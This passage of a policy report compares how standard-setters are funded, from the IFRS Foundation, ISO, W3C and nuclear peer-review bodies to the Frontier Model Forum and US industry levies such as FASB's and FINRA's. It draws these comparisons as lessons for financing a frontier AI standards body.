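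Relying on many countries also exposes the Foundation to exchange rates. Only £8.6 million of the £39.6 million in contributions came in pounds, while British salaries and related costs were £31.2 million. The Foundation lost £0.6 million on exchange rates in 2025 and £1.5 million the year before. Those losses are manageable, but the 2025 loss was larger than Australia's contribution.

### Most users pay nothing

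More than 140 jurisdictions have adopted the accounting standards, and others permit them or align their own rules with them. In November 2025, IFRS Foundation staff told the organisation's advisory council that authorities in fewer than 30 jurisdictions had organised funding arrangements (IFRS Foundation, 2025). Contributions from jurisdictions to the IASB had fallen by 38% over five years, after adjusting for inflation. Most contributors had not raised their payments each year to keep up with prices, and some jurisdictions had stopped paying.

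The IFRS Foundation's *Trustees discuss strategic priorities* (2025) reports that just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that require the standards contribute. That is just over 35 of 140, somewhat more than the staff's count. The most likely explanation is that the figure includes places where a single company or central bank contributes without any national scheme.

Inflation alone cannot explain the fall. If every jurisdiction had kept paying the same amount, prices would have had to rise by 61% in five years to reduce the value of those payments by 38%, and they rose by much less in the main contributing countries. Total payments must also have shrunk in cash terms, as the Foundation's account of reductions and withdrawals implies.

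Jurisdictions gave the IASB £13.5 million in 2025. Restoring their contributions to their earlier real value would take roughly £8 million more a year, which is not much by government standards. If 140 jurisdictions had shared the £13.5 million equally, each would have paid about £96,000. An equal split would be unfair to small countries, but most non-payers could probably afford something. Their governments have little reason to contribute, because the standards will still be available next year if they don't.

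Michel Madelain, then the IFRS Foundation's managing director, listed "Standards as a free good" first among the Foundation's weaknesses in *IFRS Foundation update*, the slides for a September 2025 presentation (Madelain, 2025). Yet the Foundation can hardly withhold its standards from countries that do not pay, since investors value the standards largely because so many companies use them.

However, non-payers would add less money than their number suggests. Many are small or poor, and collecting a few thousand pounds from each might barely cover the cost of doing so. Kazakhstan's central bank gave £8,561, and if fifty more countries gave the same amount, they would add only about £430,000. A body in this position has more to gain from persuading a few large economies to pay regularly, and to raise their payments with inflation, than from pursuing every user.

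### Cuts and the search for a fair share

At the end of 2025, the Foundation ranked lack of funding as the greatest risk to its work. By then it had removed 76 roles and created some new ones. Its headcount had fallen from 369 to 321 in a year. It gave no pay rises in 2025, and all the trustees waived their fees. Restructuring cost £1.6 million, which reduced the first year's savings.

The trustees have also decided to reduce each board from 14 members to 10 by the end of 2028. Board members other than the chairs and vice-chairs cost an average of £517,000 each a year, including benefits and employer taxes, so eight fewer seats should save about £4 million a year. That is around 6% of the Foundation's operating expenses, and half the amount needed to restore the lost value of the jurisdictions' payments to the IASB.

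Free-riding explains only some of the cuts. The Foundation had one board and 160 staff in 2021, and its staff more than doubled in three years as it built the ISSB and absorbed several older sustainability bodies. A merger of that kind would probably have led to some cuts even if contributions had been healthy. After the cuts, the Foundation still had twice as many staff as before the expansion.

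In *Outlook 2026*, a critical commentary for Thomson Reuters, Lugo (2026) argues that smaller boards could bring fewer perspectives, heavier workloads, and slower or weaker standards. She also sees the non-renewal of the IASB chair, Andreas Barckow, as a sign that the accounting board is losing ground to the ISSB. The Foundation declined to explain that decision, so its link to funding is her inference. Barckow reported that the IASB had completed around 20 major projects since 2022. The standards show no clear sign yet of having suffered, but the boards had only begun to shrink, and accounting projects take years.

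The trustees want to address free-riding with a "fair share" model, in which jurisdictions that benefit from the standards contribute to the cost. They made this a medium-term aim for both boards in October 2025. In the meantime, they asked existing contributors to adjust their payments for inflation. This was still the IASB's priority in March 2026, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Trustees London meeting* (2026). The trustees have published no formula for a fair share. With a formula, each government would know how much the Foundation thinks it owes, which might make refusal more awkward, but no law would oblige it to pay.

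In August 2026 the trustees approved five-year operating and financing plans for the two boards. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Trustees announce five year plan* (2026), the IASB's plan is for the Foundation to ask all adopting jurisdictions for money, seek contributions from capital market participants that benefit from the standards, and earn more from licences. The Foundation can draw on the IASB's reserves until this income arrives. Staff and trustees will ask much the same groups as before for more money, on a clearer principle of "shared responsibility".

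The Foundation held £49.2 million in reserves at the end of 2025, enough to cover about nine months of operating expenses. It calculated that, without further cuts, it would run out of cash by June 2027 only if its total revenue fell by about 57%. A deficit the size of the IASB's in 2025 would use up less than 3% of the reserves in a year. But the reserves are finite, and the Foundation expected its costs to rise again in 2026 as it filled vacancies and resumed postponed projects.

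The ISSB's immediate funding problem has eased. The IFRS Foundation has secured commitments from philanthropic, jurisdictional and other contributors for 2027 to 2031. Together with existing agreements and earned revenue, these give the board a way to fund its priorities throughout that period. Swiss and Genevan authorities and private donors are supporting a new office in Geneva, which is due to open in mid-2027 and will become the board's formal seat. Frankfurt will remain its base for dealing with the EU, and Montreal will keep some key functions. The Foundation will name the contributors in its annual report for 2026, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much any one donor provides.

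These commitments postpone the question of who will pay permanently. The ISSB began in 2021, and on this plan much of its money will still come from time-limited agreements when it reaches 2031. The Foundation expects to move it to a more durable model (also reported in ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Approves 5-Year Operating and Financing Plan for ISSB*) only then, as adoption of the standards matures. If the ISSB is any guide, founders of a new standards body should probably expect to need seed funding for ten years. The ISSB also had the advantage of starting inside an organisation that already had offices, staff and a reputation.

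The success of the permanent model will depend on how many jurisdictions adopt the ISSB's standards and then agree to contribute. The Foundation says that more than 45 already use them and that companies in 18 will be publishing reports by 2027. S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) counted 28 that had adopted them by April 2026, as a requirement or an option, and 12 more that planned to. Even on the higher count, the ISSB has far fewer potential contributors than the IASB, which has not persuaded most of the jurisdictions that use its standards to pay.

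The trustees consulted until 16 November 2026 on the constitutional changes needed for smaller boards. Carrying out the plans will fall largely to new leaders, including Steven Maijoor as chair of the trustees and Sam Woods as chair of the IASB.

### The American warning

Foreign companies listed on American exchanges, such as Shell and Rio Tinto, can give American investors accounts that follow the IASB's standards. Before 2007 they also had to provide a reconciliation showing how their figures would differ under American accounting rules. The SEC dropped that requirement for companies that apply the standards exactly as the IASB issues them. This saved companies a good deal of work and made the standards more valuable everywhere.

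On 10 September 2025 Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, told a conference in Paris that the SEC might have to review its 2007 decision if the IASB did not receive full and stable funding, according to ESG Today's *SEC Chair Warns IFRS Foundation Over Support for International Sustainability Standards Board*. Atkins, who was a commissioner in 2007, recalled that the SEC had considered whether the Foundation could obtain "stable funding" for the IASB. He also said that creating the ISSB must not distract the Foundation from its older duty to fund accounting standards.

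His concern was partly about money and partly about sustainability as a subject. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies' Accounting Flexibility* (2025) quotes him asking the Foundation to put accounting ahead of "specious and speculative issues". Thomson Reuters' *SEC may reconsider foreign companies' use of global accounting standards in US* (2025) notes that the administration that appointed him had been removing environmental and social policies from American regulation. Dan Goelzer, a former general counsel of the SEC, called the speech "a shot across the bow" in an interview with Treasury Today. The objection to the ISSB was older than the IASB's recent funding troubles. In a 2021 letter, *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the IFRS Foundation's Proposed Constitutional Amendments*, another Republican commissioner, Hester Peirce, had urged the Foundation not to set up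 a sustainability board.

The Foundation replied that the two boards operate and receive their funding independently, and that neither board's standards impose requirements on the other's. It said that it was already working on a long-term funding strategy, and that investors and other capital market participants had asked for the ISSB.

The IFRS Foundation's 2025 accounts mostly support the point about separate funding. Contributors assign their money to one board or the other, and the ISSB covered its own costs with £2.5 million to spare, so on these figures accounting money was not paying for sustainability work. The separation is not complete, because the boards share trustees, fundraisers and central services. The Foundation divides some of the common costs by a formula based mainly on headcount, and a different formula could make either board's finances look slightly stronger or weaker.

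Accounting Today's *SEC aims to renew global coordination of accounting, auditing standards* reports that in December 2025 Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, complained that most of the Foundation's funding went to the ISSB. The ISSB did receive 59% of contributions in 2025, but the IASB would not necessarily have received this money otherwise. A climate foundation that supports sustainability reporting is unlikely to offer the same sum for rules on leases or insurance contracts.

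A government's finance ministry may have only one small budget for international standards, so it might well cut its payment for accounting when it starts paying for sustainability. The trustees can also press it for only so many things at once. The Foundation does not publish what each jurisdiction gives to each board, so this is difficult to test. Contributions to the IASB did rise in 2025, from £15.2 million to £16.1 million, but the late payments make that less encouraging than it looks.

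At the same December conference, Nigel James, one of the SEC's senior accountants, warned that failing to fund the IASB and its counterpart for auditing standards risked fragmentation, which would make accounts harder to compare and more expensive to prepare. Requiring reconciliation again would itself add to fragmentation. It would also reduce the benefit companies get from the IASB's standards, giving them less reason to pay.

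The United States has considerable influence over the IFRS Foundation, although US public authorities give it no money. SEC chairman Paul Atkins sits on the Foundation's Monitoring Board, but the 2025 accounts list no federal agency among the American contributors. The SEC can make stable funding a condition of recognising the Foundation's standards without contributing itself.

The SEC has not proposed bringing reconciliation back since the warning. But its 2026 agenda includes possible changes to the definition of a "foreign private issuer", the category of company that can use the concession, with a proposal expected in October 2026, according to Mondaq's *Client Update*. A narrower definition could require some companies to use American accounting rules even if the IASB's funding recovers.

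## Membership fees

A membership fee is a regular payment in return for rights such as a vote or a seat in working groups, and a member that stops paying loses them. By contrast, the IFRS Foundation has little to withhold from a country that stops contributing, because the country can keep using the standards.

Membership fees differ from donations and levies in what happens when payment stops. A former donor loses some goodwill. A firm that ignores a compulsory levy still owes the money, even if it never wanted anything from the body. ISO's charges are harder to classify. ISO sets them by formula, as a levy is set, and its membership manual, from about 2014, calls them each member's "fair share" of the costs. But they are fees, because no law obliges a country to belong to ISO and those that pay get specific rights.

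Only full members have all four rights listed in the manual: to take part in writing standards, to sell them, to help make policy and to help govern the organisation. The right to sell can be worth a lot. In 2025 the IEC passed CHF 11.8 million in royalties to its national members, almost as much as the CHF 13.2 million it collected in dues, according to its accounts (IEC 2026).

### Countries that pay by economic size

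ISO has one member per country, usually the national standards body. Each pays

fee = *u* × *n*,

where *u* is the value of a unit and *n* is the number of units that ISO assigns to the member. For full members, *n* depends on gross national income, exports and imports. Correspondent members, which have fewer rights, pay for two units, and subscriber members pay for half a unit. Full and correspondent members must pay at least half by the end of March and the rest by the end of September. ISO suspends or expels those that do not pay on time.

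ISO received CHF 22.6 million in membership fees in 2024, or 45% of its revenue, according to its *Shaping the future through standards*. Most of the rest came from sales.

The IEC's dues are more concentrated. The six largest payers, known as Group A, include the United States, China and Germany. Each paid about CHF 980,000 in 2025, and together they provided 49% of the dues for standards work. The other full members paid 46%, and associate members, which have limited rights, paid 5%. Each member has one vote, however much it pays.

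Dues are steady but hard to raise. The IEC's total dues were CHF 13.1 million in 2021 and CHF 13.2 million in 2025 (IEC, 2026). Dues for standards work rose by 6.5% over those four years, roughly in line with Swiss inflation, but dues for the IEC's certification systems fell. Operating expenditure rose by 43%, partly because the IEC was investing in digital products. Dues fell from 42% of its operating income to 37%, and it has run an operating deficit for three years. Members of such bodies also own them. ISO's General Assembly, for example, sets the fees its own members pay, so it has a reason to keep them low.

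National members often pass some of the cost to companies, so a company may support ISO without paying it directly. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States in ISO, charges organisations that run the secretariats of international committees. ANSI's *additional assessment fees* bases the charge on the number of committees. INCITS, which runs American committees on information technology, listed a fee of $2,275 for most of them in 2024. Its data management committee charged $1,000 more to help fund the secretariat of an international committee.

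### Companies that pay by revenue or by tier

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, charges companies directly. The fee depends on the member's revenue, what type of organization it is and where it is headquartered. W3C's *Membership Fees* gives three examples from April 2026: a small company in India would pay $1,905 a year, an American non-profit $7,900 and a large French company €59,500.

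W3C's top membership fee works as a cap. In the fee table for memberships starting in July 2024, W3C charged €68,000 to any business in a rich country with revenue of at least €800 million. That is 0.0085% of revenue for a company at the threshold, but a hundredth of that proportion for a company with €80 billion. The cap means W3C gives up a good deal of potential income, but no technology giant can complain that it is paying for everyone else or claim to be the consortium's indispensable sponsor.

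Linux Foundation projects sell membership in tiers instead. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that hosts shared software. In December 2025 it launched the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after open protocols for AI agents. The fees below come from the Agentic AI Foundation's price list, and the membership numbers come from It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support*.

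| Tier | Annual fee for organisations already in the Linux Foundation | Members at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, limited to eight members | 8 |
| Gold | $200,000 | 18 |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | 23 |
| Associate | Free for approved non-profits and universities; no vote | Not given |

The platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a mailing-list thread that includes Cornejo's post *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), another participant quoted the foundation's promise of a guaranteed board seat for platinum members and called this "a pay for access model". Cornejo replied that such fees mostly pay administrative salaries. Both can be right, since the foundation has to pay its staff and the board seat persuades companies to pay $350,000 instead of $200,000.

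Membership fees can raise money quickly. In February, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 more gold members, bringing its platinum and gold fees to about $10 million a year at list prices. That is roughly 60% of what the IEC, founded in 1906, collects in dues from 89 countries. By August the new foundation had 247 members, including those that pay nothing, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

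A common protocol makes these companies' own software more useful. Safety tests have little of that network effect, so a safety body that charged the same membership fees might attract far fewer members.

### Nuclear operators that pay for inspection

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Utilities with no connection to the plant then faced tougher regulation and public hostility. That year they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body in Atlanta that sets standards for running nuclear plants and inspects its members against them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

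The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 showed that a nuclear accident could also harm operators in other countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the following year, and Italy closed its remaining reactors, although none was of the Chernobyl type. Secrecy had contributed to the disaster. An accident at a Leningrad plant in 1975 had exposed weaknesses in the same reactor design, but the staff at Chernobyl learned little about it.

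Western nuclear operators had a strong interest in how Soviet plants were run, but no authority over them. They could expect access only if they opened their own plants in return. A government body would have brought Cold War politics into every inspection, so the operators formed a private one, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in Moscow in May 1989. Almost every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant now belongs to it.

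WANO's main service is peer review. A team drawn largely from other operators visits a plant, watches people work, compares what it sees with WANO's performance objectives and gives management a confidential report. Confidentiality encourages staff to admit mistakes but prevents the public from checking whether a plant has corrected them. According to The Switch's *WANO*, a guide on an energy-comparison site, an operator that wants to join approaches a regional centre, signs confidentiality and non-disclosure agreements, and receives a proposal for working with the association.

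Members' dues are the main income of both bodies, but unlike W3C, neither publishes its rates, so outsiders cannot easily tell how dues are split between a company with one reactor and a company with dozens. A charge per reactor or per site would make sense, because the number of plants largely determines how many reviews each body must do. The dues also understate the cost of the system, since operators lend their own engineers for reviews.

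INPO's members have strong reasons to keep paying. *member services*, a page describing INPO's work for more than 20 utilities, lists performance monitoring, support missions, training accreditation and peer reviews. A utility could buy some of these services from consultants, but it would find insurance harder to replace. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, covers damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership for cover and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, requires operators to carry such insurance. A utility that left INPO could therefore lose its cover and be unable to operate lawfully.

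American law also requires the owners of all other reactors to help pay if an accident causes more harm than the plant's own liability insurance covers. Chief executives therefore have reason to care about a bad inspection at another company's plant, and INPO shares its ratings with them privately.

The NRC gives INPO work to do by accepting its accreditation of training programmes. The NRC's willingness to act also makes INPO's warnings more credible. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO took its criticism to the utility's board, and senior executives left.

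WANO has less support of this kind, because no worldwide regulator backs it and no single insurer covers all its members. Operators stay because they want to learn from accidents and near misses elsewhere, and because leaving would look bad to governments, lenders and other operators. These reasons have kept them in, but they do not guarantee good inspections. Tokyo Electric Power was a member when its Fukushima plant suffered three meltdowns in 2011. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how staff ran plants and paid less attention to design and emergency planning. After the accident, WANO widened their scope and made them more frequent.

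The nuclear bodies show that companies will pay a private body to point out their faults. But nuclear operators mostly sell electricity in separate markets and lose little by sharing a safety improvement. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a detailed account of how someone made a model misbehave may reveal how the model works. They also have no legal duty to pay for each other's accidents, although a serious accident could damage the whole industry's reputation.

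### The Frontier Model Forum

The closest AI equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It has 501(c)(6) status, the American tax category for business associations, but its *Our mission* rules out lobbying.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is open only to frontier developers and companies that deploy frontier models on a large scale. Applicants must show that they have the expertise and resources to do this, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). This excludes universities and small testing firms, even those with expertise in safety. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company somewhat behind the leaders can qualify.

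The Forum is small, with revenue of $2.0 million and expenses of $1.0 million in 2024, according to Siviq, which republishes the tax filings of American non-profits. The filing records a single class of voting members, so there is no equivalent of a platinum seat. It is less clear what each company pays. If all the revenue came from equal fees, each company's share would have been about $500,000 with only the four founders contributing, or $330,000 with all six companies. Those sums are close to a platinum fee at the Agentic AI Foundation and tiny for companies of this size.

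The Forum's AI Safety Fund is much larger than the Forum's 2024 budget. It began in October 2023 with more than $10 million for independent research. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists as donors the four founding companies, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three philanthropic organisations (Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation). This money is strictly a voluntary contribution, because the foundations and Tallinn got no membership rights in return.

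At first a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The developers' own association now manages grants for research into the safety of their technology. This change removed a useful layer of separation between the companies and the researchers, though it does not make the research biased.

The Frontier Model Forum publishes issue briefs, technical reports and public comments on its website, on subjects including biological risk, cyberattacks and the safety policies of AI companies. Its members also exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities under an agreement among themselves. Because only members have access to this exchange, it is probably a better reason to join than the publications, which anyone can read for free.

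Unlike INPO, the Forum does not inspect or rate its members, and no insurer or regulator requires companies to join. A company could leave and still read the Forum's reports. Members of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would need stronger reasons to stay if they were expected to pay for tests whose results might be unwelcome.

### When a large member threatens to leave

Suppose a member that provides a share *s* of all fees leaves. To keep total fees the same, the others must pay more by a proportion of

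*s* / (1 − *s*).

A Group A member provides about 8% of the IEC's dues for standards work, so its departure would raise the other members' bills by 9%. The IEC could survive the loss, which is less than 3% of its total operating income. If an AI body had six members paying equal dues and one left, the other five would each have to pay 20% more, and some of them might then leave too. The standard would also no longer cover one of the companies it was written for.

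Caps on contributions reduce *s*, but not always enough. The United Nations limits its largest payer to 22% of the regular budget, and its Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) applies the same rate to the United States. At the end of May 2026, the United States owed the FAO $156 million and a further €102 million, more than half of it for 2025 or earlier, according to the FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). China, which contributes 20%, had not yet paid for 2026 either, but had no older debts. The FAO's members have a legal duty under its treaty to pay, yet its two largest contributors can still leave it with a large budget shortfall.

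Private bodies also have limited legal means to collect unpaid dues, but they can suspend members who don't pay. This seems to work reasonably well where members value their rights, but it won't sway a government that no longer cares about its vote. At the end of 2025, members owed the IEC CHF 0.9 million in dues from all years, about 7% of one year's total.

A large member can also stop contributing work while still paying its fees. According to ISO/TC 154's *American National Standards Institute*, ANSI took an active part in an ISO committee on the exchange of business data and hosted several of its meetings, but left the committee in 2025. The United States remained a member of ISO. ISO's fees depend on the size of a country's economy, not on how many committees it joins, so such a departure deprives the committee of expertise but doesn't necessarily reduce ISO's income.

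The best protection is to have many payers of moderate size. W3C's flat top rate and the Agentic AI Foundation's eight equal platinum places both help achieve this. A body for frontier developers cannot simply copy them because there are too few such companies. It could also admit businesses that buy and insure AI, provided it gave them rights worth paying for.

### Members that cannot afford a seat

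A uniform fee that a large company can easily afford can exclude a small one. In 2002 W3C had only two rates for companies, according to its *fee history*. Those with revenue of $50 million or more paid $57,500 and all others paid $5,750, so a company's fee would rise tenfold when its revenue reached $50 million. Mid-sized companies, including publishers, later told W3C that they wanted to take part but could not justify the cost. W3C tried an intermediate level from February 2018 to February 2019, then announced a new level for mid-sized organisations.

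Smaller steps between fee tiers help small companies only if they can afford the lowest tier. At INCITS, companies with revenue under $3 million can ask for a reduction from $2,275 to $1,340. Even with this discount, the time an engineer spends on the committee is probably a larger obstacle than the fee for a company of five people.

A body that discounts fees for some members also has to make up the lost income. The International Science Council, a membership body for scientific organisations that does not write technical standards, faced this problem when it revised its dues. ISC (2026) proposes making fees more proportionate to members' means, with a correction for some members in low-income settings. It assumes that total dues will stay about the same, so other members would have to pay for any relief for poorer ones.

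Bodies with national members often offer a cheaper status with fewer rights. In 2014 and 2015 ISO tested a more generous version that let correspondent and subscriber members join up to five committees and vote on their draft standards. A subscriber paying for half a fee unit could then have the same vote on a draft as the United States. Five is a small fraction of ISO's more than 220 committees, but a poor country may not have experts for many more. Giving members a vote that doesn't depend on the size of their fee, as the pilot did, is the fairest approach for a safety standard that will affect countries with no AI industry.

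The IEC's affiliate countries pay no fees and can adopt many of its standards for free, but they are not members. This spreads the standards widely, but it has not visibly led affiliates to become members. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of affiliates fell from 85 to 78, while the number of member countries rose from 88 to 89.

Even a vote that carries no fee is of little use to a country that cannot send anyone to the meetings or prepare a position. In 2024, ISO had CHF 2.7 million, about 5% of its revenue, to build its members' ability to take part. It accounts for this money separately from membership fees, so it can help poorer members without persuading richer ones to pay higher fees.

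## Levies on an industry

A company can stop paying a membership fee by leaving the body. A compulsory levy is charged by formula to every firm in a defined class, so a company can escape it only by leaving the class, which often means giving up its business. Levies therefore suit standard-setters whose beneficiaries would otherwise benefit without paying, as long as something makes the firms pay. American law requires firms to pay levies to several private bodies, while British advertisers have funded their own regulator for fifty years without such a law.

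### The anatomy of a levy

Anyone designing a levy has to choose who pays, who collects the money, the levy base (the quantity used to calculate the charge, such as revenue or market value), and the rate. Five bodies have made these choices quite differently.

| Body | Who pays | Levy base | Rate | Collection | Recent yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB): accounting rules for US companies | Listed companies | Market value | Whatever raises the year's total | Annual bill | About $29m (2026) |
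| Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB): accounting rules for US states and cities | Brokers that trade municipal bonds | Face value of bonds traded | Whatever raises the year's total | Quarterly bill from FINRA | $15.8m (2026) |
| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA): regulation of US brokers | Brokers | Revenue, trading and staff | Fixed scales | FINRA bills its members | $1,089m (2026 budget) |
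| North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC): reliability standards for power grids | Electricity suppliers, and through them their customers | Electricity used | Whatever raises the year's total | Through the power industry | About $114m (2026) |
| Advertising Standards Authority (ASA): UK advertising rules | Advertisers | Advertising spending | 0.1%, or 0.2% for direct mail | Mostly media agencies | £11.1m (2025) |

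The class of firms that pays a levy should be easy to identify and hard to leave. Listed companies and registered brokers meet both tests because they must be on a public register to trade. But the firm that is billed may not bear the cost. FINRA's *GASB Accounting Support Fee* (2026) estimates the charge at about half a cent per $1,000 of bonds, so that brokers can pass it on to their customers.

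A good base for a levy is something firms already report for another reason. Brokers must report their municipal bond trades, so FINRA needs only $30,000 a year, or 0.2% of the amount raised, to calculate and collect the GASB's $15.8 million. Firms also have some incentive to reduce whatever a levy is based on. For example, FINRA counts each broker's registered staff on 31 December, so a firm planning redundancies saves a little by making them before then. Hardly any firm will reorganise to avoid a levy at a low rate, but the incentive grows as the rate rises.

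The rate can work in two ways. If *q*ᵢ is firm *i*'s share of the base in units, a fixed-rate levy charges

bill = *t* × *q*ᵢ,

where *t* is the rate, and the yield depends on how the industry is doing. A fixed-total levy starts from the sum *T* that the body needs and divides it:

bill = *T* × *q*ᵢ / Σ*q*.

If a recession halves every firm's base, a fixed-rate levy raises half as much, and the standard-setter has to cut its work or spend its reserves. Under a fixed-total levy, every bill stays the same, so the firms bear the risk instead. They also bear the loss from avoidance, because a firm that hides part of its base raises its competitors' bills. This gives the competitors a reason to report it.

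The GASB's levy uses the second formula. FINRA must collect $3,938,675 each quarter in 2026, so a broker with 2% of the quarter's reported municipal bond trading pays $78,774. FINRA waives any bill below $25 and divides the amount among the larger payers. At the estimated rates, this exempts firms that trade less than roughly $5 million in a quarter.

Who collects a levy determines how much the standard-setter knows about the payers and which transactions the levy covers. An intermediary that already invoices customers can add the charge at almost no cost, but it cannot charge customers who deal directly with the seller.

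### From donations to a compulsory accounting fee

The GASB has operated under both systems. In 2009 its programmes cost $5.3 million and it owed another $1.3 million to its parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation, but governments gave it only $1.2 million, according to The Bond Buyer's *Voluntary Contributions to GASB Fell Far Short*. States gave most of that, although cities and counties are far more numerous. The foundation used publication sales and reserves to help fill the gap.

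In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, let the SEC order a levy to fund the GASB. Brokers have paid it since 2012. They were easier to charge than the reluctant governments and could pass the cost to bond investors, who use the accounts. The comparison is an imperfect test of compulsion because the levy fell on brokers instead of those governments. The GASB's budget has since reached $20 million, about three times its 2009 costs, which is far more than inflation explains. Secure income may have allowed it to do neglected work, or may have weakened the pressure to economise.

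The FASB's compulsory fee is older. Under section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, every issuer (broadly, a company with publicly traded securities) pays a share of an annual "accounting support fee". According to the SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025), the fee may not exceed the FASB's "recoverable budget expenses", and the SEC reviews it each year. The FASB may also earn money from sources such as publications, but only if the SEC considers that they do not threaten the FASB's actual or perceived independence. The FASB, the GASB and their parent accept no contributions from the accounting profession, unlike the IFRS Foundation.

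CFO Dive (2026) reports that 8,706 companies paid $42.9 million in fees in 2024, an average of about $4,900 each. The largest companies pay far more because the formula is based on market value. Market value is a good base for a levy, since no company would lower its own share price to reduce the fee. Total fees fell to $32.8 million in 2025 and by another 11% in 2026. The FASB's 2026 budget is $55.3 million, slightly less than the year before, so the fees now cover just over half of it.

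The FASB's fee, which US law requires, was worth about £25 million in 2025, nearly twice what the IASB received from voluntary arrangements in dozens of countries.

However, a compulsory levy gives the state influence over the budget. The White House budget office has ruled that automatic federal spending cuts apply to the FASB's fee, even though taxpayers do not provide it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress created to oversee auditors, has fared worse. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC cut the board's budget by 9.4% and its support fee by 18.4%, to $306 million. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, defended the cuts by saying that the fee "functions as a tax" (*Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, 2026). Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor, told CFO Dive that the SEC wants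 the FASB to "do more with less" but the PCAOB to "do less with less". He expected fewer inspections at the PCAOB and no material harm to the FASB's standards.

A compulsory levy thus protects a body better from its payers than from the government. The IFRS Foundation has to persuade dozens of funders every year, but no single funder can cut its income by a fifth in one vote.

### FINRA's fees on brokers

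FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-funded private body that makes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency's supervision. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people. American law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join, so its membership fees work as a compulsory levy.

Three charges provide most of FINRA's money. According to its fee filing in the Federal Register (2024), each is based on something that affects the cost of supervising a firm. The Gross Income Assessment depends on revenue, the Trading Activity Fee on transactions, and the Personnel Assessment on registered staff. This makes avoidance harder, because a firm that moves revenue elsewhere still pays the charges on its registered staff and transactions.

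FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating revenue of $1,623 million. Regulatory fees, mainly those three charges, provide 67% of it. Users of particular services, such as examinations and registration, provide 26%, and other regulators that hire FINRA provide 7%. The budget excludes income from fines. FINRA keeps fines in a separate account, needs its board's approval to spend them, and may not consider them when it sets pay. Without these limits, its staff would have a financial reason to find violations.

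FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule* publishes enough of the Gross Income Assessment to work out a bill. In 2026 a firm pays a flat $1,200 on its first $1 million of revenue, 0.1827% on revenue from there to $25 million, and 0.3909% on revenue between $25 million and $50 million. A broker with revenue of $40 million therefore owes

$1,200 + (0.1827% × $24m) + (0.3909% × $15m) = $1,200 + $43,848 + $58,635 = $103,683.

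That is 0.26% of its revenue. The same firm would have paid $98,343 at the 2025 rates and will pay $129,075 at the 2029 rates, an increase of 31% over four years. Each higher rate applies only to revenue above the threshold, so a growing firm's fee does not jump suddenly, as it did under W3C's old two-level fee.

The rates do not keep rising with size. FINRA's *Member Regulatory Fees* sets a rate of only about 0.05% on revenue between $100 million and $5 billion, rising to 0.12% above $25 billion. A medium-sized broker can therefore pay a larger share of its revenue than a very large one, which may be fair if supervision costs less per dollar of revenue as a firm grows. The rule also provides for averaging a firm's assessments over three years, which smooths out swings caused by the markets.

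When it announced the increases, FINRA (2024) said its spending would soon exceed its income. It had already drawn more than $400 million from its reserves between 2013 and 2023 to cover deficits. Those reserves came from the sale of the Nasdaq stock exchange, and few standard-setters can expect a similar endowment. FINRA's board, which includes ten people from the industry, approved the plan unanimously. After members asked for time to prepare, FINRA delayed more than 90% of the increase until 2026. It estimated that by 2029 the median firm with at least 500 registered people would pay about $415,000 more a year, and the median firm with fewer than ten would pay $625 more.

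Then the stock market boomed, and the combined revenue of FINRA's firms reached $776.8 billion in 2025, nearly double the 2021 figure, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. FINRA's operating revenue for 2025 was about $155 million above budget, and its board approved rebates of $150 million. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), which also includes its subsidiaries, shows net income of $252.8 million, mostly from investments. After the rebates, regulatory and user fees were about 0.18% of the firms' revenue, below the long-run average of 0.30% that FINRA cited in 2024.

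FINRA has kept the increases in its schedule, even though the forecast that justified them was wrong within a year. It can argue that booms end, and that its workload may grow just when its income falls. A fixed-total levy would have lowered the brokers' rates automatically, whereas FINRA has to decide each time whether to give the money back. The SEC restrains FINRA somewhat, because FINRA must file new or changed fees with the SEC, which publishes them for comment.

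### One electricity levy in two countries

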